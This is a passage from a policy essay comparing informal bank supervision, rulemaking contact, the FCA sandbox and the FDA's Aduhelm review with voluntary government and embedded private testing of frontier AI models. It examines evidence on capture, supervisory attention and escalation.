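Section 3 gave these agencies 60 days to complete two tasks, the first of which was to create the classified tests, and set the threshold, for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". A bank can read the standard for an MRA before the examiners arrive, whereas a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered, and may not learn exactly why it is. There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since published tests might show attackers what to aim for. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon wouldn't be covered on that ground.

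The agencies' second task was to design the voluntary framework, which they finished in August but did not publish. The government's window of up to 30 days comes before a covered model goes to "other trusted partners". That can be long before the public release, although some accounts describe the window as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a few cybersecurity firms on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May, the government's window would open no earlier than 30 January and close on 1 March, two months before the public release. It is unclear from the order how the 30 days would work if the developer skipped the trusted partners and released the model straight to the public.

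The government can also help choose the trusted partners. This choice may matter as much as the tests, because a firm with early access can repair weaknesses in its software before attackers get the same model. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might benefit. An official partner list would also help developers defend their choice of who got the model first.

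The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its agreement with the government or on some other law.

The clause ruling out compulsory licensing in the White House order applies only to section 3. Under the clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Another part of the order preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to block a release, but they can still use any powers they have under other laws, such as the statute on export controls.

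Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up substantial infrastructure, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. A future administration that wanted compulsory testing would already have much of that infrastructure, but it would still need a law to make developers take part.

### Europe's cooperative year

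The European Union also began with cooperation, but it had already passed a law. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act of 2024 has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

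A month earlier the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model's risks. The Commission announced that if a signatory hadn't fully carried out its commitments in the first year, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply.

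That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. It can now demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that never signed the code has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show it meets them.

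The Act still allows the AI Office to talk privately with a developer, through a "structured dialogue", before demanding information or corrections. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This is much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid than anything in the US order, because both sides know what can follow if the dialogue fails. But developers don't need EU approval to release a model, so one could put a dangerous model on the market before the Commission had finished reviewing the report on it.

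### Examiners without powers

Some AI companies have let private evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

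The comparison with bank examiners is fair as far as access goes, since people who work inside a company can notice things that a 30-day test of a finished model would miss. On most other points the two arrangements are very different:

| | US bank examiners | US government AI testers | EU AI Office | Embedded private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Required by law | By agreement | Required by law | By agreement |
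| Duty to correct | Yes, after an MRA | None announced | Yes, if the Commission requires it | None |
| Escalation | Private agreement, public order, fines, takeover | None in the June order | Binding commitments, fines, withdrawal of the model | Publishing what they found |
| Secrecy | Findings stay secret until a formal order | Nondisclosure terms and classified benchmarks | Officials must protect business secrets | They can publish, with some redactions |
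| Exit | The bank can only change supervisors | The developer can decline | The developer can leave the EU market | The company can end the arrangement |

A national bank can leave OCC supervision by switching to a state charter, but state examiners and either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve would then supervise it. State supervisors haven't adopted the narrower federal standards, so the bank might face tougher findings on the same facts. By contrast, no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep working with an evaluator.

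Embedded evaluators also can't compel anyone to answer. If the OCC suspects misconduct, it can open a formal investigation, subpoena documents from people outside the bank, and take testimony under oath. METR's staff depend on what they can see in Anthropic's systems and what its employees show them. If they concluded that a model was unsafe, they could tell Anthropic not to release it, but the company could do so anyway.

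Evaluators can publish their conclusions, a freedom that bank examiners lack. An examiner who finds a dangerous credit model can order the bank to correct it but can't warn depositors. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's evaluators also publish independently, although the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay. Publication could work as a sanction if customers, investors or legislators act on what they read. It would help most if the report came out before the model's release, and a company that can ask for a delay has some influence over the timing.

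## Studies of how informal contact changes firms and agencies

Banks report their finances every quarter, and some fail, so economists can test whether private supervision changes what banks do. But supervisors spend most of their time on banks that already worry them. A simple comparison would therefore show the most closely supervised banks in the worst condition, which could be mistaken for an effect of supervision. To avoid this, researchers look for banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their financial health.

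### A district without supervisors

In September 1983, the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. These associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. Of the 48 people in the office's supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two of the remaining eleven were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts.

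Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move to estimate the effect of supervision. The reasons for the move had little to do with the condition of the thrifts. Texans had wanted the office since the 1950s, and their campaign made progress after the death of John McClellan, a powerful Arkansas senator who had opposed it.

The case is especially relevant to informal consultation because the thrift system separated two jobs. Examiners, who worked for a federal board in Washington, checked the thrifts' books against the rules but had no authority to ask for corrections. Supervisors visited the thrifts, judged their managers and loans, and pressed their directors to fix problems. Only the board could issue a cease-and-desist order, and it preferred supervisors to get an agreement instead. The people who resigned were therefore the ones who talked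 most with the thrifts, while the rules stayed the same as in other districts. But examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day, so the estimates partly reflect the loss of inspections as well as of informal contact.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district, of which there were about 170, with those elsewhere between the end of 1981 and the middle of 1985. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in the district:

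effect = (after − before, in the district) − (after − before, elsewhere).

Suppose risky property investments rose from 10% to 15% of assets in the district and from 8% to 9.5% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 percentage points. The actual estimate, after adjusting for local economic conditions and differences between thrifts, also averaged about 3.5 points over the period after the move. The effect had passed 7 points by the end of 1985.

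This was a lot of extra risk for firms with so little capital. A thrift with $100 million in assets would have had another $7 million in commercial property, construction and similar ventures. By the mid-1980s the average thrift's tangible capital was less than 1% of its assets, or under $1 million for a thrift of this size, so losing a seventh of the extra investments would have wiped out its capital.

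Thrifts in the district also grew 15% to 21% more than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they used more accounting items that regulators counted as capital at the time. Without those items, their capital ratios fell by about one percentage point relative to other thrifts.

Kandrac and Schlusche calculated that this led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund roughly $5.4 billion. The figure is approximate because it assumes risky assets caused failures in this district at the same rate as in others. Thrifts that failed in the district were also about three times as likely to have been short of required capital a year earlier, which suggests that officials were slow to close them.

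Falling oil prices might explain some of this, because Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. But thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to a different district. Similar commercial banks in the five states had other supervisors and showed no such change.

In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week campaign of visits, and the increase in risk-taking stopped. Enforcement actions also rose 76% above the previous year's level, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, so thrifts that became more careful that spring may have been responding to advice, fear of enforcement, or both.

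Kandrac and Schlusche reached the same main conclusions in the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found a similar pattern after a US bank regulator closed some field offices. Banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time.

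The Little Rock case is extreme because supervision almost disappeared soon after Congress had let thrifts take new risks. It doesn't show that a bank would become noticeably safer if its supervisor spent 10% more time with it.

### More attention for ordinary banks

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) provides evidence on smaller differences in attention. The Federal Reserve's twelve regional Reserve Banks supervise the companies that own banks. Their district boundaries date from 1913, and the geography of banking has changed a good deal since then. In 2014 the largest company in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A company that ranks fourth by size in one district might therefore rank eleventh in another.

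Hirtle and colleagues expected each Reserve Bank to concentrate on the largest few companies in its own district. They checked this against confidential records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014. Supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on top-ranked companies as the companies' size, complexity, performance and supervisory ratings would predict.

The economists then matched each top-ranked company with two similar companies that ranked lower in other districts, and compared them from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked companies had about a quarter fewer non-performing loans (those on which borrowers had fallen well behind). Their return on assets was also steadier, with a standard deviation 60% as large. They were about as profitable as their matches and grew at least as fast. Most of the benefit appeared during downturns.

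The evidence for steadier earnings is stronger than the evidence for better loans, which is significant only at the 10% level. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours is associated with an estimated 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. If the relationship is causal, ordinary increases in supervisors' attention make a difference.

Supervisors spend much of this time discussing risks with managers and reading the company's internal reports. The hours data can't show which of these activities helped. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may give a bank's risk managers more influence over other staff, or pass on good practices from other banks. A supervisor could do either without threatening anyone, but the banks in this study also knew their supervisors could penalise them.

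A high rank may also bring other advantages. The leading bank in a region might have more loyal customers, for example, and matching banks by market share only partly corrects for that. The comparison excludes the largest banks, since no bank of similar size ranks low in any district. The largest top-ranked company that the economists could match had just under $100 billion in assets, so the results may not apply to a bank like JPMorgan Chase. Outsiders can't check the data on hours, which are confidential, and all three economists worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks. The main findings remained in the version published in 2020.

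### One bank, two examiners

Supervisors who apply the same rules can still differ in strictness. Since the mid-1990s, most state-chartered banks in good condition have alternated between state and federal examiners, switching every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Congress wanted to spare these banks two examinations in the same year.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the CAMELS ratings that different examiners gave the same bank in examinations from 1996 to 2010. This comparison was possible because the calendar determined which examiner came next. The federal examiners came from the Federal Reserve for banks that were members of the Federal Reserve System and from the FDIC for other banks.

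| | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve members | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| Other state-chartered banks | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| All banks in the sample | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners also made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The two groups differed most over management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. This raises a concern about informal oversight, which depends heavily on this kind of judgement.

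Strictness affected banks' accounts as well as their ratings. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits than after a state one, though their lending grew at the same rate. Some banks also seemed to adjust their accounts before the federal examiners arrived, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the ratings suggest.

The rotation shows that state and federal examiners differed, but not which were right. To argue that the states were too lenient, Agarwal and colleagues point out that states with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, and that banks there were less likely to repay government aid after the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker because a poor local economy could produce both failing banks and sympathetic examiners. But the gap between state and federal ratings at an individual bank predicted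 later failure, which supports the argument somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the 2013 draft that inconsistency harms regulation, but in the summary of the published version they wrote only that it "may" do so.

State regulators objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve System, according to a press article headed *Sumit Agarwal*. The regulators' national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, sent the economists written comments on an early draft, addressing two of them at Federal Reserve banks (CSBS 2012). The economists later thanked the association for its feedback.

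The explanation for the leniency changed too. The summary of a 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributed part of it to "regulatory capture by industry constituents". A year later, the economists thought state regulators were lenient because they worried more about the local economy and had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted the revolving door as corruption.

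The later explanation is quite different from capture. A state examiner who is lenient with a bank because local unemployment is high may be making an expensive mistake, but she is trying to protect people's jobs. Calling it capture would still require evidence that banks had influenced her decision.

### Who talks to the agency before a rule appears

Researchers who study capture often count contacts, because many agencies keep records of them. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) examined the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on toxic air pollution from industry. Their study covered all ninety of these rules, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. They used the agency's index of documents for each rule to trace who had dealt with officials before the proposal, during the comment period and after the final rule.

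The period before an agency proposes a rule matters partly because of how courts protect the right to comment. If an agency changes a rule substantially after proposing it, a court may decide that the public never had a chance to comment on the final version. In 2005, for example, a federal appeals court struck down an EPA rule on monitoring because the agency had reversed its position after the comment period. Officials who want to avoid starting again try to settle the details before they publish anything. This requires technical information, much of which comes from the companies they plan to regulate. As a result, some of the real bargaining happens before the public has a right to take part.

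Wagner and colleagues argue that industry has an advantage at these less visible stages and that this affects what the rules require. Earlier studies they cite found large gaps in participation even in more open parts of the process. Cary Coglianese found that businesses took part in 96% of the EPA rules he studied and national environmental groups in 44%. In Jason and Susan Yackee's study of forty less prominent rules from four federal agencies, businesses submitted 57% of the comments and nongovernmental organisations 22%, and only a small part of that 22% came from public-interest groups. In a study of pesticide decisions from 1975 to 1989, Maureen Cropper and colleagues found that environmentalists took part in 49% of proceedings to cancel a pesticide's approval.

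Kimberly Krawiec (2013) found that the financial industry dominated agencies' meetings over the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation for industry's dominance, because anyone can comment on a proposed rule. Public-interest groups also lack the money and technical staff to follow every rule, so opening more meetings to the public would probably help only the groups that could afford to attend.

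Records of informal contact can be misleading. The law on rulemaking doesn't require agencies to log every contact before they propose a rule, so a count depends on what officials chose to file. An office that takes thirty calls from companies and records them all will look worse than one that takes sixty and records ten.

Even a complete record would not prove capture. Suppose the EPA plans to let a type of factory emit 10 tons of a solvent a year. Officials hear from companies thirty times and from an environmental group once, and the final rule allows 12 tons. The companies may have shown that no available equipment can reach 10. Officials may instead have wanted 12 all along and started at 10 because they expected industry to push back, a possibility Wagner and colleagues raise. Or officials may have given in to avoid a lawsuit.

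The log would contain the same thirty-one contacts in each case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need the engineering evidence and the staff's drafts from before the meetings. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires that the change made the public worse off. If the two extra tons caused little harm and saved a great deal of money, the companies could have got what they wanted without capturing the agency. Wagner and colleagues also consider cases where the statute leaves officials so little choice that access can hardly affect the result.

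Some researchers have compared proposed rules with final ones. The Yackees found that changes tended to favour business. Marissa Golden, who studied eight rules, found that agencies generally resisted major changes, and that the changes they did make tended to favour commenters who already supported the proposal. The Yackees' study deserves more weight because its sample was larger, although they deliberately chose rules that attracted little attention. Neither study can detect influence that companies exerted before the proposal came out.

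Unequal access is a problem even where nobody has proved capture. Officials who hear thirty accounts of what a rule will cost and one account of whom it will protect are more likely to misjudge the protection. They can correct some of this by seeking out the missing information, without waiting for proof that a company has manipulated them.

### What firms gain from private help

Companies may want private contact simply because it is useful. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms, mostly start-ups and other small companies, test new financial products on a limited number of customers. The FCA gives each firm a case officer, who helps it design the test and understand the rules. A test period lasts six months. The first group entered in November 2016, and the FCA had accepted 118 firms by April 2019.

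Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, asked whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. They compared 56 firms before and after entry, using firms that the FCA accepted later as the control group. Firms outside the sandbox would not have been a fair comparison, because the FCA picks firms that it considers innovative. A test close to this one would be the most useful for the FDA's Pre-Subs, but nobody staggers companies' access to that advice.

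After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting to enter. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, compared with an average of 6%. A comparison of 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered gave nearly the same results.

The direction of the 15% estimate is more reliable than its size, because other statistical methods also gave a positive effect. If a firm's chance of raising money rises by half and its deals stay the same size, it should raise about 50% more, not 15%. The gap may arise from how the economists handled quarters in which a firm raised nothing. They took the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, which turns those quarters into zeros but means that the estimate is not an exact percentage.

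Small and young firms gained the most, and firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated acceptance into the sandbox as a sign of quality and that case officers saved firms some legal costs. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

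Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same sandbox in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and found weaker evidence that it helped firms. Sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders, but the researchers found no evidence that the firms did better after entering than before. That would make sense if the FCA had mainly picked stronger companies. However, the study's funding data covered only 38 sandbox firms, each with one randomly chosen match, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

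Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and existing ones raised more money. Perhaps competitors learned what kind of product the FCA would accept and copied it, in which case private advice to one company also helped its rivals. But the FCA may have been choosing firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

Neither team measured whether customers benefited, and Cornelli and colleagues said in 2020 that it was too early to tell. A product that attracts investors can still be bad for the people who buy it, so these results support the claim that consultation is useful to companies but do not show whether it protects the public.

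### Why firms follow advice they could refuse

A sandbox firm usually needs the FCA's permission to carry on after the test, so it has good reason to listen to its case officer. The law professor Nicholas Parrillo (2019) interviewed officials, companies and advocates about American agencies' non-binding guidance. He found that two of the main reasons companies follow the guidance are that they need the agency's approval and that they expect to deal with the same agency for years.

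A device maker that ignores the FDA's advice about a clinical study risks having one application rejected, and it can estimate what that would cost. If the study costs $4 million and the product is expected to earn $50 million, even a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of rejection costs the company $5 million on average, which is more than repeating the study. Following the advice would be sensible even if the company thought it was wrong.

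A bank seldom faces one big decision of this kind, but it may accept a doubtful suggestion because the same examiner will be back next year to judge its management. The banks that adjusted their accounts before a federal examination fit this explanation, since no examiner had yet ordered them to. They also show its limits, because a firm that wants to please its regulator may improve its figures without fixing the underlying problem.

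Interviews can reveal motives that don't appear in financial data. They are less useful for estimating how often companies follow advice, because people may forget suggestions they quietly ignored or prefer not to mention them. It is also hard to separate pressure from persuasion, since some companies follow advice because the official has seen many similar products and is right.

### What carries over to AI

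US and British AI testers can offer developers a continuing relationship, but developers don't need their approval to release a model. Parrillo's findings therefore suggest that developers would accept suggestions more readily when following them takes little time or money. A company might well agree to spend a few days fixing a weak safeguard, but it would have much less reason to delay a profitable release by three months.

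The banking studies can't show how much conversation achieves without stronger powers behind it. When the supervisors left Little Rock, their advice and their ability to start enforcement went with them, and the staff who arrived in 1986 restored both. Anyone who cites these studies in support of voluntary AI testing is assuming that the advice produced much of the effect.

The findings about staffing probably carry over better. An agency with too few people to visit the firms it oversees will miss problems whatever its legal powers. For AI testers, having enough staff who can examine a model properly may matter as much as having an agreement that gives them access to it.

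Government testing could also help a developer's business without making its models safer. Investors in the British study seemed to value the FCA's acceptance of a firm even before the test finished. A testing agreement might likewise reassure an AI company's customers, although they can't see what the testers found or whether the company fixed it.

Counts of meetings would be even harder to interpret for AI than for air pollution, because only a developer can bring its own unreleased model to a meeting, and companies will therefore dominate the technical discussions under any arrangement. A more informative measure would be whether officials hear from independent researchers when they choose what to test and decide which results are acceptable.

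**Too few firms and too few years.** Kandrac and Schlusche could compare about 170 thrifts with many more elsewhere, at a time when failures were common. Five developers have announced testing agreements with the US government. Suppose that each has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year, independently of the others, and that the testers' advice would halve it. The chance that all five get through the year without an incident is

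0.8⁵ ≈ 33% without the advice, and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with it.

A year without incidents would be fairly likely with or without the advice, so it would be weak evidence that testing works. Even with the advice, there is a 41% chance of at least one incident, so an incident would not prove that testing doesn't work.

More data will help only slowly. Hirtle and colleagues had 24 years of results that included three recessions, and most of the benefit of supervision appeared in the bad periods. Someone who had studied only a few good years might have concluded that supervision made little difference. The US government signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, and models have changed so much since then that early results may not apply to current systems.

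Researchers could get around some of this by studying safeguards instead of companies. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model has ten safeguards, such as a filter that blocks help with computer attacks. Government testers probably wouldn't have time to examine all 200 safeguards thoroughly, so they could pick 100 at random to examine closely before release. A separate team would then try to break all 200. If it broke 30% of the safeguards that got ordinary testing and 18% of those examined closely, the 12-point difference would be about twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

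The real evidence would be somewhat weaker, because safeguards in the same model tend to fail together. Developers might also use what they learned from one safeguard to improve the rest, which would be good for safety but make the testing look less effective than it was. The developers would also have to agree to the experiment.

The alternating bank examinations suggest another study design, in which the US and British testing bodies examine the same model without seeing each other's results, then compare their findings and the changes they asked the developer to make. If one body regularly reported fewer serious problems, its staff might be more lenient, less skilled or short of time. Officials could check each explanation before concluding that the developer had captured the staff.

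## Official inquiries into consultations that failed

Statistical studies can show what a bank did after its supervisors left, but not what the supervisors had been telling it. Investigators can sometimes find that out from emails, meeting notes and interviews with staff. Official and company-commissioned inquiries have examined four cases where private oversight went badly: the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before the 2008 financial crisis, Silicon Valley Bank, the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and a crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise, which is the only AI case of the four.

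### The New York Fed before 2008

The New York Fed supervises several of the largest American banking companies. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, wanted to know why his staff had missed the dangers building up in them. He gave David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, unlimited access for an investigation whose results were supposed to stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

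Beim relied mainly on interviews with New York Fed staff. Several thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and pressed less firmly for corrections. Supervisors tended to assume that big banks could manage their own risks. One told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. He later said that senior officials had asked him to remove it and that he had refused.

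The other main finding was that an examiner who wanted to criticise a bank first had to get colleagues and superiors to agree, and the wording often became milder in the process. Some staff were also afraid to contradict their bosses.

A consensus rule can block many sound criticisms. If six officials must agree before a criticism goes to the bank, and each independently accepts a sound criticism 90% of the time, only about 53% (0.9⁶) of sound criticisms get through. If each accepts an unsound criticism half the time, about 1.6% (0.5⁶) of those get through. The rule protects banks very well from baseless demands, which may be why it seemed sensible to the people applying it. It works badly when missing a real danger does far more harm than making an unnecessary demand, as it did in 2008.

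Beim's interviews are good evidence of what staff believed, but weaker evidence that firmer supervision would have changed any particular bank's behaviour, because he was asking people to explain a disaster that had just happened. This kind of deference is also closer to Kwak's shared outlook than to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

Beim recommended hiring examiners who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, later published his report.

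In late 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations with colleagues and with the bank, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, an official worries that the questions her team has just asked about Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. A senior supervisor considered the deal "legal but shady". Officials who depend on a firm for information may stop asking questions so that the firm keeps providing it.

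The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed attributed the dismissal to her performance and rejected the criticism of its supervision. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding which account was right. The recordings are a selection from one employee's time on one team, but outsiders almost never hear supervisors talk to each other.

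### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. He released confidential supervisory material with it, including letters that banks and examiners normally have to keep secret. The review covers 2017 to 8 March 2023, so it stops before the bank run, as its preface explains.

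Supervisors issued SVB 54 written findings from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve. Some were MRAs, which are private findings that a bank must correct, and others were a more urgent version that requires immediate attention. SVB had about three times as many open findings as similar banks.

The examiners' findings had little effect on SVB's ratings. One letter quoted in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* contained two "matters requiring attention" about credit risk and loan reviews, described a continuing struggle with technology, and called management "reactive as opposed to proactive". Examiners still did not lower the management rating, because they thought managers were able and willing to fix the problems. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* notes that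 SVB was rated "satisfactory" for management and "strong" for liquidity despite its weaknesses.

Supervisors did not downgrade SVB's overall rating until August 2022. According to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, the Government Accountability Office found that they began work on an enforcement action the same month and had not finished it when the bank failed. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, the risk that mattered most, as early as 2020, but supervisors did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. They planned another downgrade, but SVB failed before they made it.

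According to Barr's review, supervisors delayed acting partly because they wanted to build consensus and collect more evidence. Beim had found much the same in New York 14 years earlier. Staff also told reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The review links this pressure to Randal Quarles's time as vice chair for supervision. Quarles denied that he had weakened supervision.

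The evidence for that part of the explanation is thin. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, considered the conclusions about a change in supervisory culture the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. Barr also had an interest in blaming his predecessor's policies, because he had taken over supervision in July 2022 and was in charge for the last eight months of the delay.

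The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts more weight on how the Fed organised its supervision. The Fed used one approach for regional banks and another for large ones. It did not adapt the regional approach as SVB grew, and it then handled the bank's move to the large-bank approach badly. The inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked much harder at how rising interest rates would affect the bank's bonds.

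That last point supports a rival explanation, which Jeremy Newell gave to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that May. Newell, a banking lawyer associated with the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large banks, argued that examiners had wrongly concentrated on compliance processes and governance. He said they also issued MRAs without ranking them by importance, so a bank with dozens of findings could not easily tell which ones might cause it to fail.

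Both explanations could be right, but they call for different reforms. If examiners were distracted, the narrower standards that US bank regulators have adopted since 2025 for issuing matters requiring attention (MRAs) should help, because a bank would receive fewer findings and a larger share would concern its finances. If examiners were slow, those standards could make the problem worse, because examiners would have to prove more before acting.

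How supervisors handled the plainly financial problems helps to tell the explanations apart. Newell himself said that supervisors knew SVB was breaking enhanced standards for liquidity and risk management, and did not enforce them. In late 2021, more than a year before the bank failed, examiners had also found serious weaknesses in its plans for a cash shortage. Distraction can't fully explain why supervisors waited after finding an important problem, so slow escalation was probably a separate fault. The late finding on interest rates is better evidence for Newell's view.

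### Aduhelm

Aduhelm is a drug that removes amyloid plaque, a protein build-up, from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The final data showed a benefit in one trial but not in the other, which had the same design.

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the results at a conference in Philadelphia with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, the FDA and the company agreed to analyse the data together. Records that the House Oversight Committee later released show a plan for weekly update calls with Dunn and informal face-to-face meetings as needed.

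The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees spent 18 months investigating the approval of Aduhelm. Their staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, more than 40 of them meetings of the joint working group.

#### What the FDA wrote down

Investigators found no official record of what was said in at least 66 of the calls and email exchanges, only scheduling emails that showed they had taken place. Biogen kept the notes of many working group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, which did not consistently file them. Device makers also draft the minutes of their Pre-Submission meetings, but the FDA has a set procedure for checking and filing those minutes. In its guidance, the FDA told drug reviewers to document "substantive" calls but did not define the word.

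The official file gives a very different impression of the review. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), found 13 meetings with Biogen on file, only five of them from the year of joint work. The file also mentioned four meetings that had no minutes or summaries. Someone who obtained it under FOIA could reasonably have concluded that the FDA and Biogen spoke every couple of months.

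#### The joint briefing document

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts for advice on the drug. The agency and the company normally send the committee separate documents, so that the experts can compare them. This time Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a single document together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs.

Biogen saw the FDA's responses in draft and got guidance on its own sections. On 9 October the FDA asked Biogen to move into the company's part of the document a paragraph that FDA staff had written, so the experts would have read an FDA argument as the company's.

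The FDA's statisticians had doubted the new analyses from the start, and after they raised concerns in about October 2019, the working group stopped inviting them. They saw the briefing document only two or three days before their comments were due. The company had more contact with the officials leading the review than the agency's own sceptics did, the same inequality that Wagner and colleagues describe in rulemaking.

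Ten of the 11 outside experts voted against accepting the one successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. An internal FDA council also took an unfavourable view in April 2021. The FDA then switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it affects a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case plaque. The FDA had told the outside experts that it was not using plaque that way, and it did not consult them again. It approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021, and three of the experts resigned.

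#### Who influenced whom

The FDA's dealings with Biogen look like regulatory capture, though some of the evidence suggests otherwise. The FDA approved Biogen's drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested it only in people at an early stage. The FDA suggested the broad wording. Some of Biogen's staff worried that it would damage the company's credibility, but Biogen wrote that it had "NO plan to push back" and apparently never told the FDA about those worries. Biogen asked for a narrower label a month after approval, once doctors had complained.

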